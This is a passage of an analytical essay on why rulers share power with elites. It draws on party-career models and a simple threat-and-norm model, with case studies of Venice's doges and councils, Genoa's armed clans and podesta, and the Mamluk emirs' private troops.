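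Magaloni's solution is for the dictator to let a party choose officials. Members who serve the party can then expect a series of better and better posts, which they risk losing if they plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top office is worth 100 to an official, a plot to seize it has a one in five chance of success, and plotting loses him 10 either way. The plot is worth 20 − 10 = 10. If he trusts the party to give him a three in five chance of later posts worth 25, loyalty is worth 15, so he stays loyal. If purges reduce that chance to one in five, loyalty is worth only 5, and he starts to look for fellow plotters.

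The dictator can still purge people, but Magaloni argues that doing so too often destroys members' trust in their careers and brings back the plots, so he has an interest in restraint. The party's promise therefore still depends on what disappointed members could do. In the example, if a plot had only one chance in twenty of succeeding, it would be worth 5 − 10 = −5. The official would stay loyal without any prospect of promotion, and the dictator would not need to offer him posts.

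Magaloni argues that legislatures and courts respond to whoever appoints their members. A party could likewise respond to its leader if he picks the people who pick everyone else. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and reduces his control over power and resources.

High officials are the hardest to satisfy, since the only better post is the leader's own. Regular succession gives them a reason to wait. Mexico's ruling party began in 1929 with a bargain among revolutionary warlords. According to Magaloni, President Plutarco Elías Calles could make that bargain only because he ruled out his own re-election. She adds in a note that a dictator must be able to deceive his most powerful colleagues into thinking that each has a reasonable chance of succeeding him. At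 most one of them will succeed him, and the others may all learn that they have lost when he names his heir.

Multiparty elections let disappointed officials leave and run against the ruling party. This is easier and safer than rebelling, so the dictator has to offer them more to stay. A party career is less attractive to a rival who wants different policies, because its posts do not let him set the party's programme and he must vote as the leaders tell him. Strong beliefs can therefore make a party harder to hold together if its members do not share them.

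### Parties that fought their way to power

Career prospects keep members loyal only while those members expect the party to stay in office. Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Beyond Patronage*, argue that patronage, the distribution of jobs and favours in return for support, therefore fails when a regime most needs loyalty, such as when an economic crisis leaves the party with less to distribute or the opposition looks as if it might win. Some members then leave to secure places on the other side. A politician who deserted Zambia's ruling party explained that "only a stupid fly … follows a dead body to the grave". Such departures make the party look weaker to those who remain.

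Senegal's Socialist Party was a coalition of local barons and Muslim leaders who could deliver rural votes. When the state ran short of money in the 1980s and 1990s, the party could no longer keep their support, and top barons defected, which led to its defeat in 2000. In Georgia, President Eduard Shevardnadze's party dominated politics in the 1990s. By late 2001, barely a third of its members of parliament remained in the party, and several of his former protégés were leading opposition parties. The regime collapsed within two years.

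Levitsky and Way think that the strongest parties also have ties that do not depend on reward, such as ideology, ethnicity or, above all, the solidarity of people who have been through a violent struggle together. Men who fought in the bush or shared a prison, and who lost friends and relatives for the same cause, are more likely to trust one another. Levitsky and Way's *Beyond Patronage* (2012) adds that such origins discourage defection and leave the party with norms and organisational structures that help its leaders keep discipline. Nicaragua's Sandinista leaders, who had come to power by revolution, never split publicly in the 1980s, despite a civil war and a severe economic crisis.

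In Magaloni's model, a member compares the value of his future posts with the value of a plot, and should leave when the posts lose their value. But a veteran may stay even when patronage fails, because leaving would mean betraying his friends or losing their respect. This loyalty may not outlive him. Levitsky and Way count a party as rooted in violent conflict only while veterans dominate its leadership, so the tie should weaken as a new generation takes over.

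Patronage alone can still hold a party together for a long time. Levitsky and Way themselves report that Mexico's ruling party had no major defections between 1952 and 1987. Besides the solidarity built by struggle, a party that has won a war usually has a loyal army and few surviving enemies, and either would discourage defection even among members who disliked one another.

The theory is mainly about whether the party stays together, and a party can stay together without its leaders sharing power. Zimbabwe's ruling party held together through the crises of the 1990s and 2000s under Robert Mugabe, who led the country from 1980 until the army forced him out in 2017. Loyalty to old comrades may make a leader reluctant to cheat them, but it may also make them slow to turn against him, which gives him more room to cheat.

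### Adding a norm to the leader's arithmetic

Coordination and party careers both depend on people who could hurt the leader. A clear rule helps them act together, and a career rewards them for leaving him alone. If they lost the power to hurt him, they could still agree that he had broken the rule, but they could not stop him, and he would no longer need to reward them. Legitimacy determines whom armed men obey, so it matters only where a ruler depends on men who are able to refuse. Of the four, only the leader's own convictions can restrain him when nobody else has any power.

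The earlier example can include it. Keep s = 0.4 and d = 0.2, with q again the chance that colleagues notice a grab and p the chance that their rebellion succeeds. Now suppose that breaking the bargain also costs the leader c, in guilt or in the loss of his friends' respect, whether or not he gets away with it. The grab is worth (1 − q × p) × (s + d) − c to him, so he keeps the bargain when

c > d − q × p × (s + d)

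Let q and p both be 0.5 and c be 0.1. Keeping the bargain is worth 0.4 to him in every case.

| What restrains the leader | Value of the grab | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | Breaks the bargain |
| The norm alone | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | Breaks the bargain |
| The threat alone | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | Breaks the bargain |
| The threat and the norm | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | Keeps the bargain |

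Neither the threat nor the norm is strong enough alone to restrain the ruler, but together they are. The bargain would end if either disappeared, so the group's cohesion can't be credited to just one of them. The norm halves the threat that the colleagues need, lowering the value that q × p must exceed from one third to one sixth.

This makes historical evidence harder to interpret. Suppose the leader gains control of the secret police and p falls to 0.2. Only a norm worth more than 0.14 would now stop him, and his is worth less, so he breaks the bargain. A historian who saw personal rule follow the capture of the police might conclude that the leader's principles had never mattered, but they had not changed, and they had helped to restrain him until then. A historian could also make the opposite error. If the balance of force stays the same but the leader grows cynical and c falls below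 0.05, he also breaks the bargain. The historian might then conclude that only his principles had restrained him, although his colleagues' troops had helped.

At the extremes, either force or belief alone explains a leader's restraint. If the threat is enough to stop him, his professed commitment to collective leadership explains nothing. If his colleagues have no chance of resisting successfully, the norm's value to him, c, must exceed 0.2, twice its value in the table. It must be larger still if he can take more, so a conviction that stops him from stealing a ministry may not stop him from taking the state. A leader who could safely seize the whole of the remaining 0.6 would need a norm worth more than 0.6 to him, which is more than the entire share he holds under the bargain.

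The formula's quantities also affect one another. A leader who no longer fears his colleagues can replace them with flatterers, and after a few years there may be nobody left whose condemnation matters to him, so c falls after p does. Rules can have the opposite effect. A fixed retirement date makes a breach easier to notice, which raises q, and p rises if soldiers think the committee has the right to dismiss the leader.

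## Did Venetian nobles stay united because each had his own force?

Venetian nobles shared power for five centuries without private armies. The republic owned the warships and its councils chose the commanders, so a nobleman who wanted an armed force of his own had to arm his servants or hire men on the mainland. Power-sharing in Venice therefore cannot have required each noble to have a force of his own. But the nobles may have depended on one another in some other material way, and together they may have been able to turn the republic's forces on anyone who tried to rule alone.

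### Who commanded the armed men

Venice's military strength lay in its fleet. The republic built its war galleys in the Arsenal, a state shipyard whose workers also guarded the doge's palace between the death of one doge and the election of the next. The councils appointed noblemen to command the galleys, and an admiral who lost a battle could expect a trial when he came home.

An admiral with a loyal fleet could still have been dangerous. In 1379, during a war with Genoa, the government jailed Vettor Pisani after he lost most of his ships. The Genoese then captured Chioggia, at the southern end of the lagoon, and many sailors refused to serve unless Pisani led them, so the government released him. He had a grievance and devoted crews, and the city was in a panic, but he served under the doge, helped to win Chioggia back and died in 1380. He may have been loyal to the republic, or he may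 have doubted that his crews, though willing to fight the Genoese, would follow him against the Great Council.

On the mainland, where Venice conquered a large territory in the fifteenth century, the republic hired captains who brought their own companies of soldiers. These companies belonged to outsiders, and Venetian noblemen travelled with the armies to supervise them. In 1432 the government suspected one captain, Francesco Carmagnola, of dealing with the enemy. It invited him to Venice for talks, arrested him and beheaded him, and his army did not come to save him.

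Venetian nobles had weapons and followers. In the thirteenth century the government banned people from carrying arms around St Mark's Square and the doge's palace, and a night watch searched suspects. In 1309 the nobleman Pietro Querini was fined for assaulting a watch officer who wanted to search him. But Venetian palaces had open arcades along the canals, while the great families of Genoa lived behind walls and towers.

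### How the nobles weakened the doge

The early doges were much stronger than the later ones. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) measures a doge's power by his ability to pass the office to a relative. Between 810 and 1032 every doge was related to another doge, and most belonged to one of three dynasties. Opponents often murdered these doges or forced them to retire, so colleagues could remove a doge even then, though by violence.

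In 1026 Doge Otto Orseolo, who had already given the highest church posts to two of his brothers, blocked a rival family's candidate for a bishopric. The family led a revolt and drove him into exile. After Orseolo tried and failed to return, Domenico Flabanico, a silk merchant who had helped lead the revolt, became doge in 1032. From then on a doge could not appoint his successor and had to consult two judges and follow their decisions. These rules already existed on paper, but later doges generally followed them. Puga and Trefler find only one more dynasty between 1032 and 1328.

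They attribute the change to long-distance trade, which had made many merchants rich enough to constrain the doge together, though none could do so alone. They note that 65 people endorsed a surviving ducal document of 960 and 128 endorsed one of 982, and that on average 59 percent of the endorsers in this period came from families that do not appear in any earlier Venetian document. This is good evidence that new families were gaining prominence, but weaker evidence that they could constrain the doge.

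The next reform came after the Byzantine emperor arrested thousands of Venetians living in his empire in 1171 and the doge sent a fleet that failed to free them. A crowd killed the doge in 1172, and the leading merchant families set up the Great Council. Each new doge had to swear a public oath listing what he could not do, such as taking state property or judging cases against himself, and the council added to the list at each election. Because the oath was public, all the nobles could recognise a breach. The doge also had to consult six councillors, elected by the Great Council, on every important decision. Puga and Trefler quote the historian Thomas Madden, who judged that by 1192 the doge could do almost nothing without the council's approval.

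The nobles also had to keep any one faction from choosing the doge. In 1229 the electors tied between Giacomo Tiepolo and Marino Dandolo and drew lots to decide, which left two hostile groups of families. From 1268 the Great Council used a ten-round procedure to choose the doge.

| Round | How the members were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 men |
| 2 | Lot, from the 30 | 9 men |
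| 3 | Vote of the 9 | 40 men |
| 4 | Lot, from the 40 | 12 men |
| 5 | Vote of the 12 | 25 men |
| 6 | Lot, from the 25 | 9 men |
| 7 | Vote of the 9 | 45 men |
| 8 | Lot, from the 45 | 11 men |
| 9 | Vote of the 11 | 41 men |
| 10 | Vote of the 41 | The doge, with at least 25 votes |

In the middle rounds a candidate needed seven votes out of nine, or nine out of eleven or twelve. Suppose a disciplined faction has 60 percent of the Great Council and its opponents have the rest. The first two lots amount to one random draw of nine men. The larger faction gets the seven it needs to name all forty in about 23 percent of draws, and the smaller one in between 2 and 3 percent. In the other three quarters, neither faction can name anyone without the other's votes. Later lots can shift the balance again, so neither faction can safely count on winning. Bribing the electors in advance is also difficult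 because nobody knows who they will be.

The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, likewise find that the procedure gave minorities some chance while favouring popular candidates, and offered some resistance to corruption. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, a mathematical study, models an assembly split into two factions and concludes that combining lots with large majorities spread representation more fairly and may have helped to keep the republic stable. These studies show what the rules would do if factions behaved as the models assume. The first election under the rules, in 1268, gives a little direct evidence. The old families had not wanted the winner, Giacomo Tiepolo's son Lorenzo, but they accepted him, and he made peace with his rival Giovanni Dandolo, who later became doge himself.

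The doge served for life, but many other officials had short terms. A nobleman who lost one election could try for another post within months, so he had less reason to fight over the result. Short terms also gave a commander or police chief little time to build a personal following.

### The plots of 1310 and 1355

In 1310 three noblemen tried to seize the government by force. The doge, Pietro Gradenigo, had led Venice into a disastrous war over the city of Ferrara, and the pope had punished the Venetians with an interdict, a ban on church services. The elderly Marco Querini, whom the government's supporters blamed for losing a castle in the war, planned the coup. His son-in-law Bajamonte Tiepolo, a doge's grandson who was popular with ordinary Venetians, was its figurehead. The third leader, Badoero Badoer, went to recruit men near Padua, on the mainland. Seventy-seven nobles from at least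 28 families joined them.

Three columns were to meet at St Mark's Square at dawn on 15 June and take the doge's palace. The night before, a commoner warned Gradenigo, who told his friends to arm themselves and their servants, blocked the entrances to the square, and ordered the governors of the nearby islands to bring their militias.

Querini's column arrived first and found armed men waiting. He and one of his sons died in the fight, and members of a religious brotherhood and the painters' guild scattered many of the survivors. Tiepolo came late because his men had stopped to loot the treasury. Residents threw stones at them from the windows, and a story that may be partly legend says a woman killed his standard-bearer with a stone mortar. A storm delayed Badoer on the lagoon, where the governor of Chioggia captured him. Tiepolo still held a strong position across the Grand Canal, so the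 doge negotiated with him instead of attacking. Tiepolo and his leading followers went into exile, and the government executed Badoer, who had brought in foreign troops.

In 1310 some nobles could still raise enough armed men to threaten the government, though they had to recruit some of them outside the city. The doge's first defenders were also noblemen with armed servants, but he could call on the island governors, who obeyed him because of his office, and on Venetians who had no part in the quarrel. Rain, looting and an informer also helped defeat the coup. It might have succeeded if the columns had arrived together before dawn. The historian Frederic Lane thought a successful coup would probably have given Venice a prince, as happened in many other Italian cities.

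A month later the Great Council set up the Council of Ten to watch the exiles. The Ten was temporary at first but proved so useful that the republic made it permanent in the 1330s. It was small enough to act quickly and secretly, so it could easily have become a danger itself. According to COVE's *Creation of the Council of Ten*, an entry in an online teaching collection, its members served for one year and could not serve two terms in a row. A lecture summary from the University of Padua adds that a state attorney had to attend its meetings and could delay a decision that broke its rules until the Ten had voted again.

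In 1355 the Ten faced a plot by the doge, Marin Falier. He had held military commands and was about eighty when he took office in September 1354. That November the Genoese destroyed a Venetian fleet, and many commoners blamed the noble commanders. Falier planned with two wealthy and popular men, Bertuccio Isarello and Filippo Calendario, to overthrow the nobles and make himself prince. A later story says he wanted revenge because a nobleman who insulted his wife had been punished only lightly, but modern historians often dismiss it.

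Falier was head of state, but he had no troops that would march against the nobles on his order, so he had to assemble a force secretly, man by man. The plan was for twenty trusted men to recruit forty followers each, 800 in all. If each of the 800 knew the plan and had one chance in a hundred of informing on it, the chance that nobody would inform would be about one in three thousand.

Rumours soon reached the Ten, who met with the doge's councillors, the heads of the night watch and officials from the city's districts. They had Isarello and Calendario arrested, and the two men named the doge under questioning. He was beheaded on 17 April, seven months after taking office. No later doge is known to have tried anything similar.

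Both plots confirm that the threat of removal was real, as the formal theory requires. Falier's colleagues discovered his attempt and stopped it within days. They used officials and guards who served the republic, and none of the Ten needed a private regiment. This fits Boix and Svolik's model of individually weak notables, and Winters's view that a stable ruling oligarchy has to disarm its members at least partly. The formal theory explains less well why the guards arrested a doge when the Ten ordered it. They may have judged that the Ten would win, but they could make that judgement quickly only because everyone expected officials to obey the councils over the doge.

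### What the nobles had to lose

The nobles may also have stayed united because their wealth depended on the republic. The best evidence for this is Puga and Trefler's study of the *Serrata*, the closing of the Great Council between 1297 and 1323. The study examines who closed the council and why.

Before 1297 a poor merchant could become rich through a contract called the *colleganza*. Usually, an investor who stayed in Venice provided all the money for a voyage, and a travelling merchant took the goods abroad and traded them. The traveller received a quarter of any profit. The investor received the rest and bore any loss, up to the amount he had put in. A successful voyage to Constantinople could double the money or more, so after a few of them a traveller might become an investor himself.

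Puga and Trefler argue that this mobility threatened the families already at the top. To test the idea, they collected the names of 8,178 men elected to the Great Council between 1261 and 1296 and grouped them by family. Their summary slides compare the early 1260s with 1293 to 1296. By the later period, 50 new families held 13 percent of the seats, and four of them were among the 50 families with the most seats. Another 47 families had lost all their seats, including some that had once been in the top group.

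In 1297 a change in the law largely restricted council membership to families who had held a seat in the previous four years. A law of 1310 defined a noble as a member of the council, and from 1323 membership was explicitly hereditary. The closure at first enlarged the council. In Puga and Trefler's model, the richest merchants avoid a revolt by admitting the newly rich, and the larger group then excludes everyone else from the best trade.

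To study the effect on trade, they examined hundreds of surviving colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342. After the closure, commoners largely disappeared from these contracts, and the most powerful nobles came to dominate them. In the 1320s the republic also reorganised the galley trade in luxury goods, which was the most profitable trade. It owned every merchant galley and auctioned the right to operate each one for a season. The winners were among the richest nobles.

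Venetian nobles depended materially on the republic and, unlike the Mamluk emirs, had no troops of their own. A merchant could not take his galley and leave, because it belonged to the republic. If he joined a rebellion and lost, he would forfeit his access to the convoys and the naval protection that made them profitable, and his family might lose its seat.

Still, Puga and Trefler write that they have little to say about rivalry among the great families because other scholars have covered it. Their evidence explains why the rich wanted to exclude newcomers, but not directly why the rich didn't fight one another afterward. They might have fought over the larger profits, as the Genoese did.

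The later history of the trade also makes it harder to believe that the galleys were the main thing holding the nobles together. Around 1400, two thirds of the noble families took part in the galley trade. But a single galley then needed capital worth about half a ton of gold, and rich families increasingly raised it from their relatives and in-laws. Between 1519 and 1528, the 46 galleys that sailed to the eastern Mediterranean averaged only two shareholders each. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 men from 17 families owned 38 percent of the shares.

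To identify these families, Puga and Trefler built a network from 6,959 noble marriages between 1400 and 1599. They counted a family as central if it had married into other central families. The most central families controlled more than half of the galley trade between 1475 and 1529, and they were largely the same families that had held the most council seats before 1297. Puga and Trefler regard them as the undisputed winners of the closure.

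The nobles' loyalty does not seem to have depended only on a share of the galley profits. As the trade passed to a few families, the excluded ones kept their seats in the Great Council, and no plot among them came as close to success as that of 1310. They may have stayed loyal because many lived on the salaries of minor offices, because a hereditary seat set them above richer commoners, or because they feared the Council of Ten. The closure of the Great Council may also have calmed the rivalries of the thirteenth century, since a family could lose every election for a generation and still keep its place in the ruling class.

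### Civic spirit and vote-buying

Venetians had another explanation for their unity, which historians call the myth of Venice. In its strongest form, the myth is that the nobles governed selflessly for everyone's benefit.

The republic worked to encourage such beliefs. Edward Muir's *Civic Ritual in Renaissance Venice* (1981) studies the city's many processions, in which the doge and the officials walked in a fixed order of rank, and the annual ceremony in which the doge married the sea by dropping a ring into it. After defeating the 1310 plot, the government made the anniversary a public holiday with its own procession. It tore down Tiepolo's palace, and a column later marked the empty site with an inscription about his betrayal. Even the plotters' innocent relatives had to change their coats of arms. A chronicle published by Fordham University describes how, before the election of 1268,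 an official called the people to St Mark's church, explained how the new doge would be chosen and what he would have to swear, and received their approval.

Everyone who watched these rituals learned that the doge was one official among others, and that the republic punished anyone who tried to become its master. These shared expectations could help colleagues and soldiers act together against a usurper even if they found the ceremony tedious. The rituals are much weaker evidence that the nobles were sincere, because a government can organise a holiday whatever its members privately believe.

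Robert Finlay's *Politics in Renaissance Venice* (1980) describes the nobles' everyday politics. They gathered outside the doge's palace to ask one another for votes, and some poor nobles sold theirs. Donald Queller's *The Venetian Patriciate* (1986) goes further, arguing that the public-spirited noble was largely a myth. It collects cases of nobles who bought votes, stole public money, and wanted comfortable posts but avoided expensive ones such as embassies. The government repeatedly passed laws against these practices, which suggests they were common.

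Queller's evidence weakens the idea that conviction alone held the nobles together. Nobles who would not pay for an embassy were unlikely to pass up a chance to rule alone out of conscience. However, the surviving records overrepresent misconduct, since a court had no reason to record that an official had done his job honestly. The evidence also does not show that the power-sharing rules were meaningless. Nobles bought votes because the votes decided who got the offices, and nobody would have paid much for a vote in a council that simply approved a prince's list. Nobles who cheated in elections could still agree that nobody should abolish them.

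Pisani's obedience in 1379 is better evidence of conviction, because he might have gained something by disobeying. But he was one man, and his motives are uncertain. Belief most clearly influenced whom people thought they should obey, and it is harder to show that it made the nobles unselfish.

### Genoa, where the clans were armed

Genoa was a merchant republic of similar size to Venice, and its great families did have their own forces. Avner Greif's *Building a State* explains Genoa's history through two clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, which descended from a tenth-century feudal lord. From about 1099, elected consuls led the city. They could coordinate the clans but not command them. The clans kept the peace because each was strong enough to make an attack by the other unprofitable.

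Greif argues that this peace held back trade. The clans could earn more by jointly winning trading privileges in foreign ports, but each new privilege also gave a clan more to gain by seizing Genoa. In a simplified version of his model, two clans divide the city's trade income, I, equally. Each also earns 5 from joint raids on foreign ships, which would end if they went to war. An attack costs 5, and a clan that has gained a slight military advantage has a 60 percent chance of winning all the trade income. Peace is worth 0.5 × I + 5 to that clan and an attack is worth 0.6 × I − 5, so it attacks once I exceeds 100. As the city grows richer, each clan must therefore spend more on soldiers and towers to stay safe, and it may prefer not to win further privileges.

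The history fits this quite well. Genoa's clans stopped cooperating after their first successes, and by 1154 Genoa had far fewer trading rights than Pisa, which had won them from Byzantium to Spain. Pisa had at most 60 percent of Genoa's population, but a single clan dominated it and had no equal rival to fear. By 1143 the Genoese clans were already building fortified enclaves, although they had been at peace for more than forty years.

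In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa marched into Italy with a large army. The clans began to share the consulship again, and within eight years they had won privileges all around the Mediterranean. In the model, an outside threat makes civil war less attractive. If the emperor would take a fifth of the income from a city weakened by fighting, an attack is worth only 0.48 × I − 5, which is less than peace at any income. In 1164 renewed war in Germany kept the emperor away. Genoa was now richer and no longer under threat from him, and the clans that had shared the consulship went to war with each other until 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194.

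The Genoese then hired an outsider, called a *podestà*, to govern them. He usually served for one year as military commander, judge and administrator, and brought his own soldiers. Greif argues that he could keep the peace because he was weaker than either clan. He could not make himself dictator. A clan could not easily bribe him to help it win, because after its victory he would be too weak to make it pay. But if one clan attacked, the podestà and the other clan together could defeat it. The city paid him well but barred him from marrying in Genoa, buying property there or socialising with the Genoese. Auditors examined his conduct for fifteen days before he left.

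Genoa's podestà system lasted until 1339, and by 1314 the city's trade was more than 46 times its value in 1160. But the clans kept their arms and went on feuding, sometimes killing one another in churches. They also recruited other families into larger armed groups, until the podestà could no longer balance them. Over the next two hundred years Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars.

Historians disagree about how the podestà kept the peace. Vito Vitale regarded him as a professional administrator and thought the clans kept the peace because they gained from cooperating. Jacques Heers thought he had enough soldiers to impose it. Greif replies to Vitale that the same gains had not prevented war under the consuls, and to Heers that a podestà strong enough to defeat the clans could have made himself ruler, which none tried to do. The reply to Vitale is weaker, because a neutral judge who settled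 disputes and kept the clans from competing for the consulship could have prevented wars even if he never changed the military balance between them.

Greif also treats each clan as a single actor for simplicity, though his notes mention a quarrel within one family. Comparing Genoa with Venice does not isolate the effect of private arms, because the cities also differed in their norms, and Genoese clans taught their members that revenge was a duty. Greif argues that the military rivalry encouraged this culture, but the causation could also run the other way, since families with a tradition of revenge need towers for protection. With the podestà's help, armed clans shared power in Genoa for more than a century.

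Genoa adopted an aristocratic republic like Venice's in 1528, and Greif writes that it finally brought lasting stability. The reform divided the nobles into 28 groups with equal representation and set up an elaborate system of votes and lots. Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated that system using data on the Genoese nobility of the time and found it too heavily biased to have reconciled the nobles. If she is right, the Genoese could not end their quarrels by imitating the complexity of Venice's elections, and any stability after 1528 must have had another source.

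## Did the Mamluk emirs' private troops keep power shared?

Unlike the Venetian nobles, the Mamluk emirs had their own armed men, whom they bought as boys and kept in their households. Of the four cases, theirs is the best test of the claim that private troops keep power shared. In 267 years no sultan passed secure personal rule to an heir, largely because of the emirs' troops. But the emirs seldom governed together for more than a few years, and they usually killed colleagues who took too much.

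### From slave boy to emir

The Arabic word *mamluk* means "owned". Islamic law forbade enslaving Muslims, so dealers brought boys from peoples outside the Muslim world and sold them to the sultan and the emirs. Most of the boys were Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea until the late fourteenth century, and most were Circassians from the Caucasus after that.

A boy whom the sultan bought lived in barracks in the Citadel, the fortress above Cairo. Teachers converted him to Islam and taught him to read and pray, and instructors later trained him to ride and to fight with lance, sword and bow. When he finished, his master freed him and gave him a horse and weapons. He still owed loyalty to that master, and he had a duty to stand by each *khushdash*, a comrade who had served the same master.

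A mamluk's sons were born free and Muslim, so they did not normally go through this training, and few of them rose high. New emirs came mainly from boys the existing emirs had bought. An emir could leave his son a house or the income of a religious endowment, but could not expect to pass on his regiment.

### Horsemen and revenue

The sultan promoted some of the freed soldiers to emir. Each emir had to maintain ten, forty or a hundred horsemen, depending on his rank. Egypt usually had about two dozen emirs of a hundred, who held the great offices of state. *A Turning Point in Mamluk History* (Levanoni 1995) describes how Sultan Baybars (r. 1260–1277) combined a jumble of regiments into a single army with three parts: the sultan's own mamluks, the emirs' soldiers, and the *halqa*, a separate cavalry corps open to free men. The emirs' mamluks stayed under their masters' direct command, though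 the state could call on them when needed.

If each emir of a hundred kept only the required number of horsemen, together they had about 2,400. The sultan's own corps was larger than that in most reigns, so by numbers alone he could have beaten them all. But earlier sultans had bought much of his corps, and those men owed him little. He needed years to buy and train enough boys of his own to outnumber them.

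An emir paid his horsemen from an *iqta*, the right to collect the taxes of certain villages. He did not own the villages and could not leave them to his son. The army office recorded every grant, and the sultan could cancel or exchange it. This made the dependence mutual, because the emir's men obeyed the emir but lived on revenue that the sultan could take away. A duke of Burgundy could withdraw to his own land and live off it, but an emir who abandoned Cairo lost his income, so he had more to gain by fighting for control of the government than by breaking away from it.

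### How emirs made and killed sultans

The Mamluk regime began in 1250, when officers of the Bahriyya, a mamluk regiment of the late sultan al-Salih Ayyub, killed his son and heir Turanshah, who had threatened them. They had not agreed on a successor, and first enthroned al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr. Within weeks she married an emir named Aybak, and he became sultan. Levanoni (1994), in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate*, explains that the senior emirs all wanted the throne and settled on Aybak as a compromise because they were sure his weak position would make him easy to depose.

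Five days later a group of the Bahriyya replaced Aybak with a six-year-old prince of the old dynasty. But Aybak remained powerful as commander-in-chief, and in 1254 he invited his main rival, Aqtay, to the palace for a consultation. Aybak's mamluks killed Aqtay there and threw his head over the wall to his comrades waiting outside. Aybak then deposed the boy and ruled until Shajar al-Durr had him strangled in his bath in 1257. The officers had chosen Aybak thinking they could remove him, but his command of the army enabled him to kill their leader within four years.

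In 1260 Baybars and other emirs killed Sultan Qutuz on a hunting trip, and Baybars took the throne. Chroniclers quoted a "Law of the Turks", under which whoever kills the king is king. The historian Ulrich Haarmann looked for older precedents for this law. Beaumont thinks the law was simply the regime's own violent beginnings projected back into a Central Asian past.

Killing a sultan was not enough to win his throne. In 1293 the emir Baydara and several others killed Sultan Khalil, again on a hunting trip, and Baydara claimed the throne. Khalil's mamluks caught him almost at once and killed him. They paraded seven of his accomplices through Cairo, and according to one chronicler the heralds called out that this was the punishment for killing one's master. Lajin, another of the killers, escaped and became sultan three years later.

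An emir's private troops mattered less for removing a sultan than for surviving afterwards. A few swordsmen were enough to kill a sultan if they could get near him while he hunted, bathed or played chess, but the emir needed a regiment once the dead man's mamluks came for him and the other emirs were deciding whom to support.

The emirs had strong reasons to strike early. A fallen emir lost his grant and often his life, unlike a Venetian noble who lost an election. Beaumont writes that victors commonly tortured dismissed officials to find out where they had hidden their money. An emir who heard a rumour of a plot against him could not safely wait to find out whether it was true. Paine's warning that arms given to an ally also equip him for a coup applied to every emir in Cairo.

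### Counting the murders

Beaumont counted fifty Mamluk sultans and found that enemies murdered 22 of them. Following the historian Robert Irwin, he distinguishes "real sultans", who ruled, from "mock sultans", usually the young sons of earlier sultans, who reigned while emirs held the power. Enemies murdered 19 of the 29 real sultans but only three of the 21 mock ones. Emirs evidently killed sultans who could hurt them and let the harmless ones live. The classification is partly a matter of judgement, though, and a murdered sultan may look more powerful in hindsight than one whom the emirs locked up.

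Humphreys (2005), in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*, counts 61 men and one woman. Neither historian explains how he counted. Humphreys dates the Mamluk period from 1238 to 1524, which adds three sultans of the previous dynasty, too few to explain the gap of twelve. He may also have included pretenders whom a faction enthroned for a few days. The share of rulers who were murdered falls from 44 to 35 percent if none of the extra twelve were murdered and rises to 55 percent if all of them were, so being sultan was extremely dangerous on any of these figures.

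The average sultan reigned a little over five years by Beaumont's count, but the emirs survived as a class until the Ottoman conquest of 1517, and mamluk households remained powerful in Egypt for almost three centuries after that. The class survived its internal quarrels because the emirs were fighting over the same posts and grants. A victorious emir wanted to take over the loser's villages, so he had no reason to abolish the system that assigned them.

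### Shared spoils or plain greed

Historians disagree about whether anything besides force regulated these struggles. Beaumont quotes Winslow Clifford's dissertation on the years from 1250 to 1340: "violence was never the true cement of the early Mamluk state". Clifford argued that the Mamluks had a manageable way of dealing with one another, which contained conflict by distributing resources fairly evenly and rotating power within the elite. He called the result a dynamic equilibrium. In his account, a practical bargain held the state together, and he was wary of explanations based on common values. In *Ubi Sumus?*, Clifford (1997) describes the model behind Ira Lapidus's influential older account as deterministic. In that model, a society holds together because its elites agree on values and persuade everyone else to adopt them, with force in reserve.

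Irwin takes a much lower view of the emirs, calling their factions "hardly more than coalitions formed by the greedy and the ambitious". Beaumont agrees and goes further, arguing that once the emirs had rejected hereditary succession, they recognised no principle of legitimacy except power itself. In Beaumont's reading, violence was the source of authority rather than a sign that it had broken down.

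Beaumont himself describes the killing of six rulers between 1257 and 1310, which is hard to reconcile with a system for containing violence. But the emirs might have used the murders to enforce the bargain that Clifford describes. If so, the victims should often be sultans who had taken more than their share.

Officials reckoned Egypt's land revenue in 24 parts, of which custom gave the sultan four, the emirs ten and the halqa ten. In 1298 Sultan Lajin ordered a new survey that cut the combined share of the emirs and the halqa to about eleven parts and set most of the rest aside for new troops. Emirs and guardsmen murdered him within a year, though they also hated the favourite he had made his deputy. Turanshah had threatened the officers who killed him, and the emirs who killed Khalil were, in Beaumont's word, disaffected. These killings support a version of Clifford's theory in which the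 bargain was real but rested on the threat of murder.

Personal loyalty did not reliably hold the factions together either. Comrades who had served the same master (khushdash) often fought one another. Beaumont cites the governors of Damascus who rebelled against Baybars and against Qalawun, sultan from 1279 to 1290. Each was a khushdash of the sultan he rebelled against.

The tie between master and mamluk was stronger, but it could also break. Van Steenbergen's *On the Brink of a New Era?* (2011) describes the fall of Yalbugha, an emir who ruled Egypt behind the young sultan Sha'ban. By November 1366 he had beaten his last rival and built a hundred warships to attack Cyprus. In December he narrowly escaped an attempt on his life at his hunting camp across the Nile from Cairo. Many of his own mamluks were among the rebels, who had the sultan with them. Yalbugha held the Cairo bank and an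 island in the river, but a ship's captain brought the rebels about thirty of Yalbugha's new warships. They crossed, captured him and handed him to his mamluks, one of whom cut off his head.

Hundreds of horsemen who formally belonged to Yalbugha turned against him in a few days. Levanoni blames his harsh punishments and the greed of soldiers who had grown used to comfort. Van Steenbergen objects that modern historians have mostly repeated the chroniclers' moral judgements. Barquq, who took the throne in 1382, benefited from a similar desertion when the emir Ali Bay tried to ambush him and Ali Bay's own mamluks abandoned their master in the fighting.

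Some followers did stay loyal after their master's death. Khalil's mamluks avenged him when he could no longer reward them. Yalbugha's secretary took his master's head from the killers by night, searched for the body, had the two stitched together and buried them in the tomb Yalbugha had built. But an emir could not count on such loyalty when he needed it most, and his strength depended on what several hundred men would decide at that moment.

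### When one man gathered the force

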